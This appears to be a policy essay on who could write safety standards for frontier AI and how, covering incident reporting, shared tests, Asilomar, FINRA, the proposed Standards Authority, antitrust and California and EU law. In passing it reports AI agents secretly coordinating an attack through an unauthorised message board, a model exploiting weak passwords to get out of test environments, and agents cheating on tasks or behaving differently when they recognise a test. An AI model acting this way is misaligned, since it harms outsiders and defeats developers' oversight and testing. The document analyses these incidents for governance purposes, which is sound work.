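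But a company that reports on itself chooses what to emphasise. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate the Hugging Face incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI's agents had coordinated the attack over several days through an unauthorised message board. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), the blogger thezvi found this account far more revealing than OpenAI's own report, which he thought included too little about the company's decisions and safety culture. He often criticises AI companies, but outside investigators do have less reason to spare a company embarrassment.

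These failures were also small enough to learn from. They did real damage to outsiders, but nothing close to the catastrophes that worry people most. Such feedback could improve a standard before a disaster if milder failures come before the worst ones, but nobody knows whether they will.

### What developers could standardise now

People can write rules for the staff and computers around a model without understanding its inner workings. Much of the security that frontier AI needs is ordinary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on security practices points out that policies and physical protections developed for conventional software are just as important for AI, although companies must add measures for new risks. The flaws that Claude exploited included weak passwords, which security engineers have known how to prevent for decades.

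Incident reporting is another good candidate for a standard. The standard could define what counts as an incident, how long a company should keep its transcripts, how soon it must report and what the report must contain. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already covers the detection, investigation and external reporting of serious incidents, and in September 2026 OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common reporting protocols. A common format would help investigators compare cases from different companies, which is hard when two developers may use the same word for different problems.

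Developers could also agree on how to document tests: which version of the model they used, which tools and safeguards it had, how many attempts it got, and any signs that it recognised the test. These records would help other people see a test's weaknesses, though they wouldn't fix them. Government institutes from ten jurisdictions, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, completed their first joint guidance on testing in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They also discussed unsolved problems in testing AI agents.

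Shared tests can be useful even when nobody can explain the results. Suppose a laboratory gives several companies' AI agents the same tasks, a few hundred times each, and one agent cheats in 1 per cent of runs while another cheats in 60 per cent. Anyone could see that the first was more trustworthy on those tasks without understanding either model.

A difference that large would probably not be noise. A buyer could avoid a model that cheats in most runs, and a standard could set a maximum rate. A low rate would be harder to trust, because a model that recognises the tasks as a test might cheat more elsewhere. Developers could also train their models specifically for those tasks, so testers would have to keep writing new ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on safety evaluations describes the measurement of AI safety as "still relatively immature", which is a reason to treat any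 maximum rate as provisional.

Practitioners therefore know enough to write standards for security, record-keeping and testing conditions, but not yet enough to write standards for certifying a frontier model as safe. The standards they can write now are still worth having, because they would have dealt with several causes of the 2026 incidents.

### Asilomar and rules for unknown hazards

Scientists have written workable rules for a hazard before they understood it. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and insert it into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them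 biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume.

Nobody at Asilomar could say how likely an accident was, so the scientists ranked experiments by their best guess of the risk and matched the precautions to the rank. The safest experiments needed only ordinary laboratory practice. Riskier ones needed sealed cabinets or special rooms, along with bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The scientists wanted to postpone the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines based on this approach in 1976 and began to relax them in 1978, after experiments and experience suggested that the original fears were exaggerated.

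Nobody has traced an outbreak to this research. The rules may have prevented one, or the hazard may have been small all along. Either way, Asilomar shows that practitioners can agree on sensible precautions early and loosen them as they learn.

Several things made this possible. The NIH paid for much of the relevant American research and could withdraw its grants, so it could enforce the rules without a new law. Few people were yet making money from the technique, so scientists who paused lost some time and perhaps a discovery, but not a market. Microbiologists also had long experience of handling dangerous germs. Compliance was still imperfect. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco used a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH had certified it, and the public found out only months later.

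Like the biologists of 1975, AI developers have the advantage of being few enough to meet in one room, but the comparison is otherwise less favourable. Private investors fund frontier AI, and no single funder can make compliance a condition of the money. A company that pauses may lose customers to one that does not. The biologists' weakened bacteria died outside the laboratory even if the scientists forgot a precaution, whereas Claude's test environments had to be configured correctly, and Claude could exploit weak passwords once it was online.

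The biologists' evidence also lasted longer. Once they had shown that a weakened strain could not survive in the human gut, they could use that strain for years. An AI developer has to repeat much of its testing for every new model, and evidence from earlier models tends to become less reassuring as models improve.

AI companies have nonetheless adopted something like Asilomar's sliding scale. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds that companies' policies set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and require stronger safeguards once a model reaches one. This is a reasonable way to act under uncertainty, and it could form the core of a shared standard. But the biologists knew which genes they were inserting before they started, so they could choose the right laboratory. AI developers find out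 what a model can do by testing it after much of its training, and in 2026 some models got out during the tests.

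## Who would write the standards for frontier AI

Practitioners know enough to write some useful rules for frontier AI, but most of them work for the companies that would have to follow those rules. The delegates who met in 1896 came from several industries, which had different things to lose from a bad wiring code. A committee on frontier AI could draw on far fewer groups.

### People, computing power and access

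A committee member judging a draft rule about frontier models needs the skill to study them, the computing power to run experiments and access to the models themselves. Companies have accumulated all three. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in a 2023 study that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that companies owned about 80 per cent of the computing power in AI supercomputers, up from about 40 per cent in 2019. In December 2025, scholars at the Brookings Institution warned that control was still becoming more concentrated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025).

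These figures cover industry as a whole, so they overstate the share held by the few frontier developers. Other companies can also catch up with them. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the Chinese company Moonshot released a model in July 2026 that almost equalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Access to unreleased models is probably the tightest constraint, because a university can hire good researchers but cannot make a company share its model. Nguyen and colleagues point out that developers grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. An outside tester who publishes something embarrassing may worry about not being invited again. Researchers can freely study open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but studying them does not reveal what a company's unreleased model can do.

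### Whether AI researchers form a profession

It would be easier to balance the interests of the people writing the standards if AI researchers could act independently of their employers, as doctors sometimes can. But AI researchers have no licence, enforceable code of conduct or disciplinary body. A researcher who resigns over safety can do similar work at only a few other companies, which face the same commercial pressure. The alternatives are universities, government institutes and non-profits, which usually pay less and have less access to the models.

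Many researchers also own shares in their employer. A researcher with $5 million in shares would lose $100,000 if a strict rule cut the company's value by 2 per cent. The researcher might still vote for the rule, but an electrical code panel would treat the shares as a financial interest.

Confidentiality agreements make it harder for employees to speak out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, expected to give up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After journalists reported this, OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. A few weeks later, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public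 about risks. California has since given legal protection to some employees who report catastrophic risks.

Researchers have bargaining power, because their skills are scarce and California generally does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and Google let the contract lapse.

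Employees showed this power most strongly in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. The employees had been about to sell some of their shares at a high price, so it is hard to tell how far they acted from loyalty and how far from financial interest. They used their power to support an executive against the board that was meant to supervise him.

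Two researchers publicly warned about the dangers of AI in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Bilal Chughtai, formerly of Google DeepMind, wrote that AI might kill everyone, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Such resignations draw attention to a problem, but they also remove critics from the companies making the decisions.

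AI researchers are not yet a profession in the way doctors are. They can embarrass an employer and sometimes change its decisions, but no organisation could send them to a standards committee to represent the field rather than a company. Academic societies could nominate members, as the electrical engineers' association did in 1896, but few of their nominees would have first-hand knowledge of the newest models.

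### The Frontier Model Forum and the proposal of July 2026

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. It aimed to identify best practices, support safety research and share information with governments, according to Access Partnership's *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic launch industry body for advanced AI*. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose* describes an executive board through which the founding companies lead, and an advisory board of outsiders. INPO gives outsiders a similar role, but it also inspects its members, whereas the Forum publishes advice that nobody has to follow.

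OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would have given government a bigger role by strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. It would also have overridden state laws on AI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

That same month the government intervened without any settled procedure. It imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its two most powerful models, and it asked OpenAI for significant changes before a release. Both companies thought this was excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the release of its models. Demis Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call".

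Hassabis published his own plan on 14 July. In Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the proposed standards body would work as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. A model that scores above certain thresholds counts as a frontier model, whatever country it comes from.
2. The developer voluntarily shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release.
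3. The body tests whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, whether it deceives people and whether it tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is involved.
4. After release, the developer works with the body to fix any critical weaknesses.
5. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model must pass them before its developer can release it in the United States.

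The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would help write them at first. Later, the body would write its own and keep them secret so that companies could not train their models to pass. Industry would provide most of the money. Hassabis told Axios that independent experts should hold a majority on the board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. He hoped the body could start work before the end of the year.

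In the second step, "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer could hand over a model two days before release and still comply. Kahn describes the proposal as "at least 30 days", which would be a much stronger rule. Hassabis also does not say how dangerous a model would have to be to fail, or who would decide.

The plan won support from people who rarely agree. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, usually opposes regulation but preferred the plan to direct government control.

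### How the White House plan stalled

In July unnamed people told Bloomberg that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped design the White House's version, an AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Wall Street firms, which worried about cyberattacks, would help set the standards. The president had not yet seen the plan. A White House official confirmed only that the administration was considering several proposals, according to Claims Journal's reprint of the story.

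The SEC was a surprising choice, since its job is to protect investors, but Kahn explains that it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation and supervise it. CAISI was the more obvious candidate, but its director resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. A rule against anyone with that kind of experience would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best.

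The White House plan had stalled by September. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Hadas Gold, 2026) says that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly advised Trump against a standards body. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese-language summary of reporting by The Information, attributes the stall to public opposition from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Both explanations could be true. Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes".

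### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. In an essay on 12 September, Dario Amodei called for slower development and for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had begun talks before the essay appeared. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on a body based on Hassabis's idea.

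Most of the other details come from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had provisionally named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

| | What company leaders have said publicly | What unnamed sources told reporters |
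|---|---|---|
| Founders | OpenAI says it is working with Anthropic and Google | The same three companies |
| Government's role | Hassabis proposed federal oversight | None at the launch |
| Testing | Hassabis wants the body to test models before release | Undecided, since CAISI already does some testing |
| Who is covered | Hassabis would cover any model above the thresholds, open or closed | Probably not Meta or most open-weight developers at first |
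| Enforcement | Hassabis would start with voluntary tests and later require them | No powers described |
| Board | Hassabis wants an independent majority | Membership rules undecided |

Many of the public statements describe Hassabis's July proposal, not what the three companies have agreed. The companies may have changed his plan considerably, and dropping federal oversight would itself be a major change.

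李's summary lists four planned functions for the Authority. It would support testing by outsiders before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, work out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit independent auditors. Practitioners already know enough to write most of these rules.

The working group has also discussed who might lead the Authority. Candidates included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The companies had not yet approached everyone on the list, and some may no longer be under consideration.

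The most recent detailed reports date from late September. By then the companies had not said who could join, how votes would work or what would happen to a member that broke a rule.

### What FINRA can teach

Hassabis and the three companies took FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator, as their model. It has more than 3,000 member firms, and most firms that sell securities to the American public must belong to it. FINRA can fine a broker or expel a firm, which usually puts the firm out of business. Public governors must outnumber industry governors on its board, and small, medium-sized and large firms each elect some of the industry governors. The SEC approves most changes to FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties.

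Part of this structure came out of a scandal at FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which also ran the Nasdaq stock market. Dealers on Nasdaq bought shares at one price, sold them at a slightly higher one and kept the difference. They quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks, dealers almost never quoted odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8. The smallest difference was therefore 25 cents a share instead of 12.5, so an investor who bought 1,000 shares and then sold them paid the dealers at least $250, when competition might have cut that to $125.

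Within days of the first newspaper reports, dealers in several large stocks began to use odd eighths, and the difference between their buying and selling prices fell by nearly half. Federal investigators found that dealers had pressured colleagues who offered customers better prices. In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD for failing to police the dealers and concluded that the dealers had too much influence over it. The NASD agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. It also separated its regulators from its stock market and gave the public more seats. The dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits.

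The SEC was supervising the NASD throughout, so having a public supervisor does not guarantee that problems will be caught. Two outsiders found the problem because anyone could analyse stock quotes. Outsiders cannot analyse AI companies' internal tests and transcripts, so an AI standards body would need to publish much of what it finds to allow the same kind of check.

Critics say FINRA is still too lenient, and Kahn collects several examples. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but applied the label to none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG works with law firms that handle securities disputes, so its clients may benefit from such findings, but Bennett spoke from experience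 inside FINRA. Nguyen and colleagues add that even a board with a public majority can start to favour industry if its public members develop conflicts of interest.

FINRA is also independent in a way that an AI body would struggle to copy. No single firm among its 3,000 can threaten it by leaving, and the law would not let most of them leave anyway. If three companies funded the Standards Authority equally, each could take away a third of its budget by leaving at any time. The Authority's staff would find it hard to fail a founding company's model just before an important release. A law that made membership compulsory would remove that threat, but the staff would still deal with the same three companies every day.

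### Would it keep competitors out?

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to the dominant companies writing them. Gomez has a commercial interest in looser rules, but he could still be right about how rules written by those companies would work.

Hassabis would exempt startups and universities until their models reached the frontier. That protects small developers, but it could also exempt dangerous models. He wants the body to update its benchmarks as AI improves, so the frontier would keep moving up, and a model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become less dangerous when better models appear. Hassabis warned in July that open-source models could have such abilities within 18 months, and by then they might fall below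 the threshold. A fixed threshold for each dangerous ability would solve this, but it would cover more small companies every year.

Smaller developers would find compliance harder. Suppose the required tests and paperwork cost $10 million a year. A developer with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.05 per cent of it, while one with $200 million would spend 5 per cent. The standards body could reduce this gap by charging fees in proportion to revenue and providing the computing power for tests.

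Open-weight developers have a further objection. Nobody can recall or repair a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so if three companies that keep their best models closed required every developer to be able to withdraw a model, they would in effect ban open release. Such a rule might be justified for the most dangerous models, but it would also remove a cheaper competitor, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the companies had cared more about safety or about limiting competition.

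The plan to leave out Meta and most open-weight developers at first does not help them much. 李 reports that the Authority's standards could apply to them later, if their models become capable enough, and they would have had no part in writing those standards. The electric light companies made the same complaint about the insurers in 1896. Supporters can point to Hassabis's promise of board seats for the open-source community, but it is not clear that the three companies have kept that promise.

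### The antitrust problem

Competitors who write rules together also risk breaking the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. The risk is lower if they share information about a cyberattack or agree on a common way to test models, because they can still compete on everything else. An agreement to release better models more slowly is much more likely to be illegal, because it limits competition over the product itself.

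Fear of antitrust law may discourage even harmless cooperation. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that it could deter companies from joint testing and sharing information and resources. Anthropic has asked for clearer rules on whether AI companies can collaborate on safety standards, according to Lawfare. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July 2026 with a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats. Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

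The companies soon went further and asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's phrase means building defences to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and exemptions at the same time. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, but they also suggest how the companies could hold safety talks.

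On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow their products' improvement and that this harmed paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Stan explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) that their evidence consists almost entirely of public statements. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need an antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

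The consumers treat these statements as an offer, an acceptance and a confirmation. The companies can reply that publicly supporting the same policy is not an agreement to restrict output, and that working on a standards body is different from slowing down. Hassabis's suggestion that the standards body could coordinate a slowdown weakens the second reply.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether cooperation on safety needs special protection from antitrust law. Most reject an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies, such as a letter in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. One expert notes that industries have often used safety to justify standards that reduce competition. Another points to the Supreme Court's ruling against the engineers' ban on bidding,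 which may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

Existing law gives standards bodies some protection. Under a 2004 statute, a body that notifies the government of its work can limit any damages to actual losses instead of three times that amount. But the statute covers only bodies whose procedures include openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus, and it does not protect the companies that take part. A closed group of three developers would probably not qualify. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also thinks the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

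The experts' position seems right for testing, security and incident reports. The companies can write those standards under current law, and a more balanced committee would lower their legal risk. But if a joint slowdown is ever necessary, elected officials should decide on it. If the companies decided, they would be restricting competition among themselves, and the public would have to trust their reasons.

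### Doing without a supervisor

Self-regulation also has critics who do not compete with the three companies. Stan reports that Bill Gates called it insufficient for AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, understands why Hassabis would start with voluntary rules but wants independent audits and a precise timetable for making the rules compulsory. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, argues for going further in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*.

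Supporters reply that government regulation might be worse. An article in City Journal argues that self-regulation is most likely to produce sensible measures, since no political party has persuaded voters that it has a better plan. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control. In June, the government restricted Anthropic's models by order, with no published procedure, which supports his concern about political control. Critics of the current administration and critics of the AI companies may both have reason to want a body that neither the administration nor the companies control.

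That is a good argument for keeping a president at a distance, but it does not show that the companies can supervise themselves. INPO had the backing of a public regulator that could shut down a plant, whereas nobody could punish a grid company for breaking its industry's rules until 2007. The Standards Authority, as reported, would start out much closer to the grid companies' arrangement.

Starting without a supervisor could still be reasonable as a temporary step. The three companies could write reporting rules in months, while Congress might take years to pass a law, and a later regulator could adopt the rules that worked. But lawmakers might treat the Authority as a solution and lose interest. Someone who worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new body.

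### Applying the balance rule

Under the NFPA's balance rule, one interest could normally hold up to four seats on a committee of 12. The first decision is whether Google, OpenAI and Anthropic count as one interest or three. They should count as one, together with smaller and open-weight developers, because the NFPA groups members by role, not employer. The three companies are rivals, and each would object to a standard that favoured another, but they would all gain from a lax standard or one that kept newcomers out.

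| Seats | Who could fill them | What they add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Developers: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, and one from an open-weight or smaller company | Knowledge of the models | They must follow the rules |
| 2 | Independent testers, such as METR | Experience of how models fail | They depend on developers for access |
| 2 | Government specialists in cyberattacks and biological weapons | Knowledge of the worst hazards | Secrecy and political pressure |
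| 1 | A business customer, such as a bank or hospital | Experience of models in use | Wants the newest model quickly |
| 1 | An insurer | Pays when things go wrong | Few past claims to learn from |
| 1 | A safety engineer from aviation or nuclear power | Methods for dangerous systems | Little experience of AI |
| 1 | A civil society group | Speaks for people whom AI affects | Little time and money |

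The last seat matters because many of the people AI harms will never be customers of the company responsible. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want civil society, creators, users and others affected by AI to have a say in the rules. One seat in twelve may be too few to represent all of them.

At full attendance a change would need eight votes, so the eight other members could pass a change the developers opposed only if they all voted for it. If each of the eight had a 10 per cent chance of siding with the developers, independently of the rest, all eight would vote together only 43 per cent of the time, and the developers could block most changes they disliked.

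Giving one of the developers' seats to another outsider would make a large difference. The nine outsiders could then lose one vote and still have eight, and on the same assumption they would get at least eight about 77 per cent of the time. But the committee could also more easily overrule developers who were right, as the electrical panel did when it discounted what charger makers knew about their own products. That risk seems worth taking for rules about security and reporting, which outsiders understand well. For detailed rules on how to test a model, the committee should be slower to overrule the people who built it.

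Sorting members into categories would be difficult. Google makes chips, sells cloud computing, develops models and has invested in Anthropic, so it could plausibly claim seats as a supplier, a developer or an investor. Christiano has the technical knowledge and government experience an outside expert needs, but he should count as a developer in any vote because he sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Letting former employees fill some of the independent seats if they sold their shares and waited a year or two would be better than excluding everyone who has ever worked for a frontier developer.

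A committee with eight independent members could still write the rules that three AI companies wanted if only those companies had seen the models, because the independent members would be voting on evidence the companies had selected. Insurers in 1896 could inspect a burned building themselves, and another engineer could easily repeat Kennelly's measurements of copper wire. Outsiders on an AI committee would also need to be able to check the evidence themselves. They would need access to unreleased models, enough computing power to run their own tests, and a salary that does not come from the companies they are judging.

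## Ways to join practitioner standards to public authority in AI

A government with the legal power can make a company hand over an unreleased model or postpone a launch, which no standards committee can do. But governments usually need practitioners to tell them what to look for. Laws in California and Europe already combine practitioner standards with public authority, and company leaders, researchers and legislators have proposed other ways to do so.

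A hypothetical case makes these approaches easier to compare. Fourteen days before the planned release of a new model, the developer's testers find that it can, without human help, break into the computers that run water treatment plants. The developer adds a filter that blocks requests for such attacks. The head of testing thinks users will get around the filter within days, but the executives think it is good enough and want to launch on time.

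### Private standards on their own

Under purely private standards, a company's executives decide whether to launch a model. A standard might require them to record the company's tests, but they don't have to show the record to anyone outside. Anthropic already gives its models to CAISI and AISI, the American and British government testers, before release. When a developer does this, officials might discover the same ability the company found in its own tests. They could urge the company to wait, but neither body can forbid the launch.

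Mueller and Yoo think private standards do better than regulation on structure, expertise, speed and reach across borders. Reach is probably their best argument for using private standards in frontier AI, because a model released in one country is soon available in most others, and a developer could follow one international standard more easily than dozens of national laws. But a standard's reach matters little if the companies with the most dangerous models can ignore it.

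A standard also has to contain something that would settle the dispute. In *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, Yoo (2026) lists five components: performance requirements, disclosures about data, methods of validation, protection against attacks, and an acceptable level of risk. Yoo would compare the risk with what happens without AI, not with zero risk. For the water plants, that means asking how much the model adds to what human hackers can already do. The comparison is fair, but under private standards the company that wants to launch the model would make it.

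### California: companies write, the state checks

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and in 2025 the legislature passed SB 53 to carry out their recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the new bill "much narrower". The final text also dropped a plan to let the attorney general write further rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The state's technology department can only recommend that the legislature change the law.

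SB 53 places its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and have revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's emergency office about serious incidents within 15 days. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

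*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind this approach. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. California therefore trusts companies to design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and lets officials check it. The law is partly a way of collecting information for later laws. Singer and colleagues think the state still needs more capacity to assess models and better information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, which shows how hard it is to keep expertise independent in this field.

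In the water plant case, the 15-day deadline would fall one day after the launch. The deadline probably wouldn't apply anyway, because the law's list of incidents covers events such as actual harm or a model deceiving its developer outside a test, and doesn't include an ability that testers discover. The state would normally learn of the problem on launch day, from the company's published report.

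The executives would still decide. If their framework promised stronger safeguards for a model like this, the attorney general could sue for up to $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes. The company could also change its framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The head of testing might be the state's best source of warning. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. A report could reach the attorney general well before the launch, but SB 53 gives the attorney general no power to stop the launch.

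### Europe: private standards with legal weight

The European Union's AI Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves much of the detail to private standards bodies, as EU law has long done for toys and machinery. If a company meets a standard that the EU has officially listed, authorities must presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method, but must then show that the method satisfies those requirements.

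JTC 21, the committee writing these standards, belongs to two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that its members come largely from industry. Academics and civil society groups may join, but many lack the money or do not know that they can. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, counted 143 members in early 2025 and found that 55 per cent worked for companies or consultancies. The NFPA's balance rule would normally limit any one interest to a third of the committee, although it would divide those companies among several interests.

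The standards are also late. The European Commission, the EU's executive, requested them in May 2023, and the committee expects to deliver them at the end of 2026. Most duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products in August 2027. In 2026 legislators postponed these to December 2027 and August 2028, and the missing standards were a key reason. A slow committee can therefore delay a law even if nobody on it intends to. The Commission can write its own specifications if the process fails, but it would need the same scarce experts.

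Frontier models fall under a separate part of the Act, which covers general-purpose models. No standards existed for them, so the EU produced a code of practice, which took nine months. Independent experts chaired the work, and more than a thousand people and organisations took part. Gardhouse and colleagues report complaints that several large American developers had privileged access near the end of the process. The code appeared in July 2025. So far 24 developers have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta has refused. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

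The code lets companies choose the tests and safeguards they consider "appropriate", and nobody has to approve a model before it goes on sale. In the water plant case, the developer would decide whether the risk was acceptable, using criteria it had written in advance. It would usually have to bring in outside evaluators, who might learn of the problem before the launch. The Commission's AI Office would receive the developer's report on the model by launch day.

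After that, the Commission can test the model itself, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, or about eleven days' revenue. A developer that disagreed could challenge the Commission in the EU's courts, or avoid the dispute by launching everywhere except Europe.

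### A self-regulator with a public supervisor

Hassabis's standards body would see a model earlier. If a developer shared its model 30 days before release, the testers would already have had it for 16 days when the developer's own staff made their discovery. The body could only advise the developer to wait while participation was voluntary, but once passing the tests became compulsory, the model could not go on sale until it passed. A developer that disagreed would presumably appeal to the supervising agency and then to the courts, as stockbrokers can. Such appeals often take months, so it matters a great deal whether the model stays off the market in the meantime.

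Nguyen and colleagues think a body of this kind could work, but they identify five unresolved questions:

- **Independence.** Industry money could make the body lenient, as it did with credit rating agencies.
- **National security.** Some findings would themselves be secrets, and foreign spies would want access to the body's files. If it worked too closely with intelligence agencies it could become one of them in practice. If it kept too far away, dangerous abilities might go unexamined.
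- **Legitimacy.** Allies may not accept an American body funded by American companies. The public may not trust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.
- **Access and talent.** The body needs a guaranteed right to see models, and people who can test them properly.
- **Measurement.** Models soon reach the top scores on many tests, testers often leave out how uncertain their results are, and a certificate goes out of date when the model changes.

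In the water plant case, a detailed account of the attack would help other testers check for it, but it would also help attackers, so the body would have to decide who could read it.

The main proposed remedy is to separate three jobs. One group would write the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean, another would build shared testing tools, and a third would evaluate the models. AI companies would not fund the specifications but would pay for the tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks.

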